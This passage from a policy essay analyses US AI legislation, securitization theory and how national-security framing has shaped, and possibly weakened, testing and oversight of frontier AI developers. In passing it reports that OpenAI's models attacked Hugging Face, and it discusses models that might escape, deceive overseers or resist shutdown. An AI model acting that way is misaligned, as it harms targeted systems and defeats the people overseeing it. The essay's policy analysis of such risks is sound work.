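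In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) puts the combined total a little lower, at $21.3 million. By Sledge's count, that is about 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries, and it is nearly three times the quarterly lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped defeat a candidate it disliked without getting one who opposed regulation. Its money is also hard to credit with the result, since the other side spent almost twice as much.

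The networks became more cautious afterwards. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

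Money can influence legislators without deciding an election. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes an effort to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A member of Congress who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might drop a safety bill without anyone outside the office knowing. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, which does little to change who wins but may earn goodwill from people almost certain to be in the next Congress.

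The chip bills are a serious problem for this explanation. They threaten sales by Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, which lobbied against them. Yet leaders reportedly agreed to include them, while a testing programme that would have cost developers much less never left its committee.

The developers weren't united against regulation either. OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements in September, and Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. A large lobbying total for the industry therefore shows that the companies care about the outcome, but not which outcome they want.

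The cost to companies does help explain how strict a bill can be and still pass. SB 53 became law in California where SB 1047 had not, and the limits on investment in China survived the negotiations that removed the GAIN AI Act. In each pair, the measure that became law left large American companies more freedom.

### The Romney framework

A chip ban targets a foreign adversary, uses existing government machinery, and imposes some of its cost abroad. The AI Kill Switch Act does none of these things, so comparing the two can't show which advantage matters most. A bill that names a foreign adversary but regulates American developers makes a better comparison, and Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, proposed one in 2024.

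Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework on 16 April 2024, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). (Jerry Moran, a senator from Kansas, is not Nathaniel Moran, the Texas representative behind the Kill Switch Act.) The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. In the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney said that it aimed at "preventing foreign adversaries and bad actors from misusing advanced AI".

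When the senators asked for comments, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, praised the framework but wanted it to go further. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that increasingly autonomous systems could be hard to control and could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people.

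The senators turned the framework into a bill in December, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, but they did not take that advice. U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the process had four steps:

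1. During development, the company would follow government standards for protecting the model from theft and for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses.
2. Before releasing the model, the company would run a test that the office had designed and send in the results. The test would measure how much the model added to what a person could do without it.
3. The office could then take up to 90 days to review the model's safeguards.
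4. If the safeguards were inadequate, the office could prohibit the release. The company could ask for a second review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could have cost up to $1 million a day. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would also have had to identify their foreign customers. The sponsors softened the bill a little with what they called "a presumption of approval", according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

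The bill barred the office from requiring tests for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. The office could have measured the kind of hacking ability that OpenAI's models later used against Hugging Face. But it couldn't have made a company check whether a model might escape or deceive its overseers, unless that bore on one of the listed risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the bill, described it in broader terms than its text, as a safeguard against "the misuse and misalignment" of frontier models (MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*).

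Calling this an adversary bill is also a slight stretch. The findings mention terrorists and "adversarial nation state regimes", but the power to stop a release depends on the model's risk to national security, whoever might use it. On a strict reading of the operative text, the bill's primary code would be misuse, with a note about foreign adversaries. But the title, the findings and the sponsors' statements all relied heavily on the adversary framing.

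The framing was not enough to get the bill passed. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page from a science policy news service, lists no action after the bill's introduction on 19 December 2024. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* records the bill as defunct.

That result is what one would expect if the burden on American developers or the need for a new enforcement office mattered most, because the bill imposed heavy duties and required such an office. If a foreign adversary were enough to move Congress, one would have expected the bill to do better.

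The timing weakens this evidence considerably. Congress ended 15 days after the bill was introduced, and almost no bill could have passed in that time. Romney was also retiring, and he hoped only that the bill would be "a starting point for discussion". The framework's history is slightly more informative because the senators had been promoting it for eight months, but that is still a short time for a proposal to create a new regulator.

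### Threat and burden compared

The table sorts the main American measures by the threat they name and by who would bear most of the burden. It is current as of 8 December 2026.

| | Burden mainly on foreign companies and users, or on government agencies | Burden mainly on US firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreign adversary** | Defense Department ban on DeepSeek (enacted); Remote Access Security Act (passed the House); MATCH Act (leaders reportedly agreed to include it in the defence bill); No Adversarial AI Act (introduced) | Limits on investment in China (enacted); AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts (leaders reportedly agreed to include them in the defence bill); GAIN AI Act (negotiators removed it); Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (lapsed) |
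| **Loss of control** | None | California, New York and Illinois laws (enacted); Hawley–Blumenthal bill, AI Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act and Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (no vote in either chamber) |

The burden on American firms does not alone decide whether a measure succeeds. The measures in the right-hand column all impose such a burden, yet the investment limits became law, and congressional leaders reportedly supported two bills that would restrict or complicate Nvidia's sales.

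The requirements a bill places on firms seem to matter more. Most of the adversary measures that advanced restrict what Americans may sell to foreigners, whom they may fund or which foreign products the government may use. The Chip Security Act would go a little further by adding a way to check a chip's location. None of them regulates how an American company trains, tests or releases a model. Romney's bill did, and in that respect it is closer to the loss-of-control bills than to the other adversary bills.

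The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Romney's bill, also allows fines of $1 million a day and went to the same Senate committee. Romney's bill was stricter in one important way, because it would have let the government forbid the release of a model that did badly. Neither bill has any recorded action after its referral. In this pair at least, the adversary framing gave no visible advantage to a bill that regulated domestic development.

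This is only a hypothesis, because it rests on about a dozen federal measures and depends mostly on one of them. If Romney had introduced the same bill two years earlier and it had passed, the table would suggest that strict rules for developers can pass under an adversary framing.

Some of the placements are also debatable. The Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act would each burden some American companies as well as foreign ones. If both moved to the right-hand column, only the Defense Department's ban and the unpassed No Adversarial AI Act would remain on the left.

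Legislators did not pair these threats and burdens at random. A member who worries about China naturally proposes an export control, while a member who worries about loss of control has to regulate developers, because they could prevent it. Since each threat usually comes with its own kind of remedy, the effects of the two are hard to separate. The bills also differ in age, in their sponsors' influence and in how much President Trump disliked them. The state laws passed under different leaders and contain mostly light duties.

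The biggest gap is the empty cell, a bill that names loss of control but gives most of the work to the government. Such a bill could pay for alignment research, as Representative Kevin Kiley wanted, or fund tests of models that companies submit voluntarily, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Neither would require much of American developers. If the bill passed easily, the burden on companies would look like the main obstacle to other loss-of-control bills. If it stalled as they have, that would be better evidence that Congress resists the subject itself.

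## What securitization theory says

Securitization theory deals with how issues come to be treated as security threats and what follows. It gives reasons to think that a security framing could either weaken oversight of frontier AI developers or help such oversight become law. The framing may help a bill pass and also change what the bill does, for instance by turning attention from American developers to China.

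### The basic model

*Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) treats security as a type of politics that can apply to many subjects. A speaker with some authority declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object, usually a nation, and that ordinary measures won't be enough. If an audience accepts this claim, the speaker gains the legitimacy to take measures outside normal politics.

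The Covid lockdowns are a familiar example. In early 2020 many governments said that a new virus threatened people's lives and could overwhelm hospitals. Most people accepted this, and police could soon fine someone for sitting in a park.

The theory leaves open whether the threat is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells explain in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a successful securitization means only that the speaker's account was persuasive. A researcher can therefore study how Congress reacts to warnings about runaway AI without first deciding whether the warnings are correct. But legislators can't use the theory to decide which warnings to believe.

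Wæver, who coined the term, warned that states might use securitization to expand their power without good reason, and he generally preferred to return issues to ordinary bargaining. Hobson and Corry write in *Existential security* (2023) that he was partly answering scholars who wanted "security" to include poverty and the environment. He thought they had not considered how security's us-and-them logic would affect those subjects. Someone who wants Congress to treat AI safety as national security faces the same objection.

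### Accepting a threat and approving a measure

Later writers paid more attention to the audience. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that a speaker succeeds only if the words suit the audience's concerns and the circumstances. He also distinguished the public's moral support from the formal support of a body, such as a parliament, that can authorize the measure.

Roe's *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (2008) draws on Balzacq's work to study Britain's decision to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An audience may agree that a threat exists and still reject the proposed response. Many Britons thought Saddam Hussein was dangerous but opposed the war. The government went ahead after winning a House of Commons vote by 412 to 149.

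This distinction fits the AI bills well. Hardly anyone in Congress denied that China was a rival, yet the GAIN AI Act failed. The September 2026 polls suggest that the loss-of-control bills had the public's moral support. Their sponsors lacked formal support, which House Speaker Mike Johnson could withhold by not scheduling a vote.

### Governing by risk

Olaf Corry argued in 2012 that governments often deal with danger in a calmer way, which he called "riskification". A threat is a direct cause of harm, such as an enemy preparing to attack, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible, such as a city's location on a flood plain. Governments try to defeat a threat, but they manage a risk for as long as it lasts.

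Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapt a scheme with three categories. Treating a danger as a threat justifies secrecy and largely unconstrained action, while treating it as a risk justifies precautions and safety margins. Ordinary politics treats it as one consideration to trade off against others.

A ban on selling chips to China follows the logic of threat because it names an opponent and tries to deny it something. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice follow the logic of risk because they address dangers that may never cause harm and don't require an enemy. These two exceptions to the adversary framing's advantage may therefore have passed because legislators could treat them as ordinary risk regulation, like rules for medicines or aircraft.

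Governing by risk can continue indefinitely, unlike a war, because there is always more risk to reduce. Hobson and Corry warn that this could spread security measures more widely than anyone originally intended.

### Two speeches in Congress

Two speeches by House Republicans, one about cloud access to American chips and one about losing control of AI, show how the parts of the theory apply.

| | Mike Lawler, floor debate, January 2026 | Kevin Kiley, Judiciary hearing, September 2025 |
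|---|---|---|
| Speaker's position | Sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act | Committee member |
| Referent object | The United States | Not stated; apparently people in general |
| Threat | The Chinese Communist Party using American technology through the cloud | AI that its creators don't understand and that begins to improve itself |
| Audience | The full House, about to vote | Witnesses and members at a hearing on state AI laws |
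| Measure | Export controls on remote access | More federal support for safety and alignment research |
| Response | Passed 369–22 | The next speaker changed the subject |

Kiley described a graver danger than Lawler did. His remark that "we only get one shot at" the problem sounds like a warning about survival, but he asked for research funding, which is ordinary politics. Lawler asked for a stronger measure, though it was still a kind of licensing that the Commerce Department already applied to shipments.

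Neither speech was a complete securitizing move under the original theory, because neither speaker asked to break any rules. The different responses also do not prove that Lawler's framing was more persuasive, because his audience could pass his bill that afternoon, while Kiley's could only listen and reply at the hearing.

### Threats to humanity

Most securitization concerns states or similar groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009) argue in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that this is because such groups can easily portray one another as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for dangers to individuals or to the whole world. Humanity as a whole lacks the government and army that a nation has, and the rival it usually has.

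In securitization theory, macrosecuritization refers to cases in which the referent object is larger than a state. A macrosecuritization can also tie many smaller security issues together. During the Cold War, governments presented coups, border disputes and even school curriculums as parts of one struggle between communism and the free world. Humanity is therefore only one possible referent object larger than a state, and a speaker who claims to defend the free world may not mean all of humanity.

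Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar, asked in his dissertation why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. Its abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that because no world government can act for humanity, the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Their leaders hear competing accounts of the danger, one in which humanity must protect itself from a technology and another in which the nation must protect itself from a rival that might use it. If the national account prevails, each power puts its own strength first and joint action fails.

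Sears names three influences on which account wins:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much influence the domestic groups promoting each account have, and what their interests are
- what political leaders believe about the threat

He examined three cases in detail, namely atomic energy, biological weapons and AI.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

The atomic case runs from 1942 to 1946. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling the bomb before anyone used it, but they refused. After the bombing of Hiroshima, the idea gained powerful supporters, and in January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to work out a plan.

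The main difficulty was that a peaceful nuclear industry and a bomb programme need many of the same materials and plants. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that many proposals for international control began with this overlap. Inspectors visiting a national power programme might not notice if the country diverted some of its uranium to weapons.

In March an American committee proposed a way around this. An international Atomic Development Authority would run the dangerous activities itself, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. Inspectors would not have to judge what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one at all would be a violation.

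Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the UN commission in June. He added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then agree on controls.

Each plan left one side vulnerable. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while America still had bombs. Gromyko's would have disarmed America without giving it any way to check that the Soviet Union was not building bombs in secret.

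In July, President Harry Truman told Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others couldn't arm. The American military tested two bombs in the Pacific that month. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

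The three influences fit these events. America's monopoly was valuable and obviously temporary, which gave both sides a reason to hurry. The scientists who favoured control had less power than the officials who wanted to keep the bomb. As for the leaders, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes Truman as "only half persuaded" and says Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

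### How far the atomic case supports Sears

Fear of a rival clearly mattered in 1946, but it isn't the only possible explanation for the disagreement over who should disarm first. Two leaders who cared only about humanity might still have disagreed, because neither could be sure the other would keep their word. In that case, better ways to verify disarmament might have helped more than describing the danger differently.

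Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), attribute the failure to a conflict between warnings that humanity may soon end and a system of sovereign states based on the assumption of an indefinite future. They argue that this conflict pressured diplomats in the 1940s to treat nuclear weapons as something the world could live with forever.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), by the same author as the forum post, makes a related argument at greater length. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were. By the time most people recognized the danger, armies and alliances had come to rely on them. The chance of nuclear war in any one year also seemed low, so each government could leave the problem to the next. The author thinks the same could happen with AI if the risk of misalignment looks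 small each year but adds up over decades.

Applying the theory can also lead to circular reasoning. Sears counts a case as a failure when states' response is not enough to remove or reduce the danger. A researcher who infers from the weak response that the national account prevailed cannot then use that account to explain the response. Testing the theory requires separate evidence of what leaders believed, such as Truman's letter to Baruch.

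The second case, biological weapons, is less bleak. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the powers agreed on a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled their programmes for national security reasons, including America's wish to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. But the case shows that national security concerns can lead towards a measure that protects everyone.

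National security and humanity's security overlap. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) argues that neglecting humanity's survival in nuclear weapons policy also undermines national security, because the central aim of national security is survival. The same would be true of a loss of control over AI severe enough to threaten everyone, so an American senator could want to prevent it for the sake of national security alone.

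### Who would act for humanity?

Hobson and Corry object to the goal of security for humanity because somebody has to decide what threatens humanity and what to do about it, and in practice that would be whoever already has the power to decide. They fear that a "global security elite" would do this work and that it would extend existing hierarchies among states. They add that governments have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilization, and have sometimes excluded people from both.

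The Baruch Plan illustrates their point. The Soviet Union could describe it as an American attempt to keep the only bombs while inspecting everyone else, which was partly true during the transition. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later made a similar inequality more durable. It allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, subject to a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, and bars its other members from having them.

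An agreement to limit advanced AI would probably begin with the United States and China, and other countries could be left out. That is a good argument for giving those countries a say, but a weaker one against acting at all, because an uncontrolled system would also harm countries that had no part in building it. The argument also applies less to domestic safety laws such as California's, which increase a government's power over companies in its own market but not over other governments.

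### Research on AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested some of these ideas on 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and recorded how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20% of the coded passages concerned regulation and under 2% concerned militarization. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, about 3% concerned regulation and about 11% militarization. The report mentioned China 696 times. The researchers conclude that the executive order mostly follows the logic of risk and the commission's report mostly follows the logic of threat. They think each body's mandate influenced its language and that the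 president's politics may have too, though they call the evidence about politics inconclusive.

Most of the expert texts presented AI as a danger to humanity. These included a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an exception. It refers to the free world but mainly presents the United States as threatened by China.

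In these texts, people who wrote about an enemy hardly ever wrote about regulation in the same passage. The code "regulation" appeared together with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" only once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic".

These numbers come from a small and varied collection of texts. Some of the texts that call AI catastrophic are appeals for regulation, which partly explains why catastrophic language and calls for regulation overlap. We would also expect a defence-minded commission to write about military matters. The study therefore shows that the two vocabularies tend to occur apart, but not that talking about China makes a legislator less willing to regulate developers.

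Chinese officials have also described AI as a security matter. Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that China's central government had securitized AI to mobilize local governments, companies and the public. Even a government that doesn't need votes to pass its laws may need its audience's cooperation to carry them out.

### Does an ordinary bill count as securitization?

Congress followed its own rules when it passed its AI measures. Suspension of the rules is a routine procedure despite its name, and so is adding measures to the annual defence bill. Under a strict reading of the 1998 theory, passing the measures this way counts as normal politics.

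Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* (2016), proposes a looser test, which requires only that a speaker identifies a threat, a relevant authority changes its behaviour, and the speaker justifies the change by citing that threat. Floyd drops the requirements that an audience approve and that the threat concern survival. By this test, the ban on DeepSeek in the Defense Department is a securitization, and the chip bills would become one when officials began to enforce them.

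The looser test makes the theory easier to apply to legislatures but also less distinctive. Even a food-safety law could meet the test if a minister named a threat and inspectors changed their practices.

Andrew Neal's *Security as Politics* (2019), a study of the British Parliament, helps explain why the strict test fits legislatures so badly. Neal argues that security was once largely a matter for ministers and secret agencies, but that members of Parliament have since made it part of their normal work, holding inquiries, amending bills and disagreeing about details. Congress treats chip controls in much the same way, with lobbying, committee votes and bargaining over which chips to ban.

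A legislature can authorize extraordinary measures by an ordinary vote, so it helps to consider a law's procedure separately from the powers it creates. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act by recorded votes six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, and the act greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers.

On this measure, the loss-of-control bills are more unusual than the chip bills, which mostly extend decades-old trade controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow forced shutdowns of commercial products. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence outright to protect humanity. It comes closest to a securitizing move in the original sense, and no chamber has accepted it. A duty to report on training and testing can be justified without claiming that survival is at stake. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare such duties to routine practice in the drug and aviation industries.

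The White House's abrupt restrictions on new OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2026 may be a better example of securitization than any bill. If Politico's account is right, officials cited possible security risks and acted without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A study of votes alone would miss actions like this, even though they directly affect how the government oversees developers.

### Two predictions

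Vuori (2025) describes a long-standing division between researchers who study what triggers securitization and those who study its effects. Judging securitization's effect on oversight requires examining what legislators and agencies do to developers after they begin to treat AI as a security threat.

Sears's argument suggests that oversight will weaken if the nation is what needs protecting and a foreign rival is the threat. American developers then become part of the national defence, so rules that slow them down seem to help the rival, and outside scrutiny seems to risk exposing their secrets. The government may still supervise the companies closely, but mainly to keep their models secret and ahead of the rival's.

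Dangers that countries share lead to the opposite prediction. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and therefore makes its own developers add safeguards. A government that wants to stop China from stealing a model might require better protection of the model's weights, which would also keep the model from criminals. The government would be acting for national reasons, but domestic developers would bear the duty and other countries would benefit.

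The two accounts predict different observations:

| What to examine | If the framing weakens oversight | If the framing helps oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Legislators drop or narrow a duty that had been likely to pass, citing a foreign rival | A stalled duty becomes law after sponsors present it as a security measure |
| Information | Officials classify test results and incident reports that used to be public, and no independent body can check them | The government gains access to models or records that companies could previously withhold |
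| Scope of testing | Tests cover theft and hostile use but leave out loss of control | Tests for hostile use also look for escape, deception or resistance to shutdown |
| Agencies | Staff and money move from testing models to enforcing trade controls | Agencies use tools built for trade controls to supervise domestic developers |

Enacting a chip ban doesn't by itself support either prediction, because the ban could pass alongside stricter, weaker or no rules for developers. A speech isn't enough evidence either. Johnson cited China when he argued against a moratorium, but he also trusted companies to regulate themselves, so he might have blocked the safety bills anyway.

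The best evidence would come from a single duty that its sponsors began to present differently without changing its requirements. If support rose after they started calling it a security measure, and former opponents cited security as their reason for switching, the framing probably helped. If the sponsors had to remove the parts about loss of control to win those votes, the result would be mixed, because the law would pass but cover less.

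Both predictions could also be right, but about different duties. A government worried about China has obvious reasons to make developers guard their model weights and to stop them from publishing their test results. Counting laws would hide that difference, so each duty needs its own comparison.

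## How security framing can weaken oversight of frontier developers

Since 2025 the US government has focused its testing of AI models on hacking, weapons and foreign rivals, and has kept much of that work secret. Security framing explains much of this. It explains less about why federal law puts so few duties on developers, because many people who cite China when arguing against such duties would oppose them anyway.

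Some people oppose regulation regardless of how it is framed. Security framing weakens oversight only if it changes what somebody does. It might persuade an undecided legislator to reject a rule. It might also lead officials who are willing to oversee developers to spend their time on hostile use and neglect loss of control.

### Racing

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that safety rules at home help a foreign rival. A country that follows this argument gives up safety oversight now to beat the rival, and plans to write the rules later from a position of strength.

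In March 2025, AI companies cited the rivalry with China in their advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also wrote about China, but it used the rivalry to argue for more testing, asking for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system.

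Abiri accepts that national security matters and asks whether deregulation would improve it. The argument for deregulation needs three assumptions, and Abiri rejects them all:

- **Speed buys a lasting lead.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- **Rules slow companies down.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- **A lead makes the country safer.** Without oversight, dangerous abilities spread to enemies and criminals, and countries rush to deploy systems they can't control.

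The shrinking gap can support either side. A lead of only months is a poor reason to give up safety rules, but a country could also lose such a lead by pausing for a few months. The claim about rules and innovation is the weakest, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, as Abiri notes. The third assumption matters most for loss of control, since a system that escaped its American developer would be of no use to America.

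President Trump's repeal of the Biden administration's AI executive order in January 2025 is a clear example of racing. The order had required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump said such requirements threatened American technological leadership, and the Action Plan that followed described a race for "global dominance".

The repeal would probably have happened without the race with China. The Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised it, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. That passage did not mention China. Companies used the China argument long before anyone proposed frontier AI rules. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

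The argument that America must win the AI race may have more effect on people who haven't made up their minds. Support for caution about AI was much weaker in the poll where choosing caution meant accepting the risk of falling behind other countries. But the argument doesn't always succeed, even in Congress. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws even though its supporters said America would lose the race without it.

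Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the government dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023 but kept the security assessments and the controls on political content. Even a government that fears losing a race evidently keeps some rules, in China's case the ones that protected the Communist Party.

### The American institute changes its name

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute after the same 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", check adversaries' AI for backdoors, and help protect American companies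 from burdensome foreign regulation. The statement did not mention misalignment or loss of control.

People disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

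The centre's public work since then fits Carvao's reading better. It has published research on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In October 2026 its partner Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model would help a novice with work that has both harmless and dangerous uses. In November the centre asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do alone (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

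These projects deal with foreign models or human misuse, and none would show whether a model deceives its overseers or resists shutdown. The way DualChem began suggests that a focus on national security displaces such tests. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area related to national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Officials could have chosen loss of control only if they already thought of it as a national security matter.

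But the old institute had not done much public testing for misalignment either. Its joint tests with Britain's institute in late 2024, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, mainly covered biology, hacking and software development. The administration also did not abandon the subject entirely, since its 2025 Action Plan called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, led by the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI's help.

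The evidence of displacement is stronger after July 2026. By then OpenAI's models had attacked a real company, so loss of control was arguably a "demonstrable" risk by Lutnick's standard, but the centre's next known projects were about chemistry and uplift. This evidence is still not conclusive, because the partnership behind DualChem dated from February 2025 and the centre may have done other work that it could not publish.

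Opposition to regulation itself also played a part. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", which suggests that concern about China wasn't what turned him against strict safety rules. Britain put "security" in its own institute's name the same year and went on to fund alignment research, so the name alone doesn't determine what such a body studies.

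The American centre has since changed its name again. Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence" (Dinner, 2026, *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name sounds closer to the worries about runaway AI, but the chemistry and uplift projects both appeared under it.

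### Secrecy

CAISI was gaining influence in May 2026, when it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in place after what Politico called a renegotiation (Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*).

A month later Trump gave the leading role in a new testing scheme to intelligence and security agencies. Anthropic had revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software, which hackers could exploit. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the scheme as follows:

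1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The order gave the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. Within days, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

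Some secrecy is reasonable. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a public test could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But the executive order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to Congress's auditors. Regulators of medicines and cars, by contrast, publish criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine.

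Outsiders also can't check whether the test is any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's work. These centres have staff who can already handle classified material, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Their review would correct mistakes without making the test public, although the public would still have to trust reviewers it could not question.

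The administration has withheld much more than the test questions. It finished the voluntary framework in August and decided to show it only to participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but did not clearly define either condition (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Publishing a definition of "state-of-the-art" would not help a hacker. The framework excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download.

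The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the 132 pages the government released in September revealed very little. The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information).

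The framework seems to have left out loss of control as well. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes tests of hacking ability. These bear on loss of control, because a model that can't break into computers will find it harder to escape. But they don't show what a model might do without being asked, which is the question the Hugging Face attack raised. A second Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that the framework had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model caused a real incident. The July attack was such an incident.

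Of the effects described so far, the secrecy of the tests is the one most clearly due to the security framing, because moving the work to the NSA made classification the normal way to handle it. Opposition to regulation explains why the tests are voluntary. Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft in May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks objected (BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026)). That opposition doesn't explain the secrecy, because a voluntary scheme can publish its results, as CAISI did under Trump until June.

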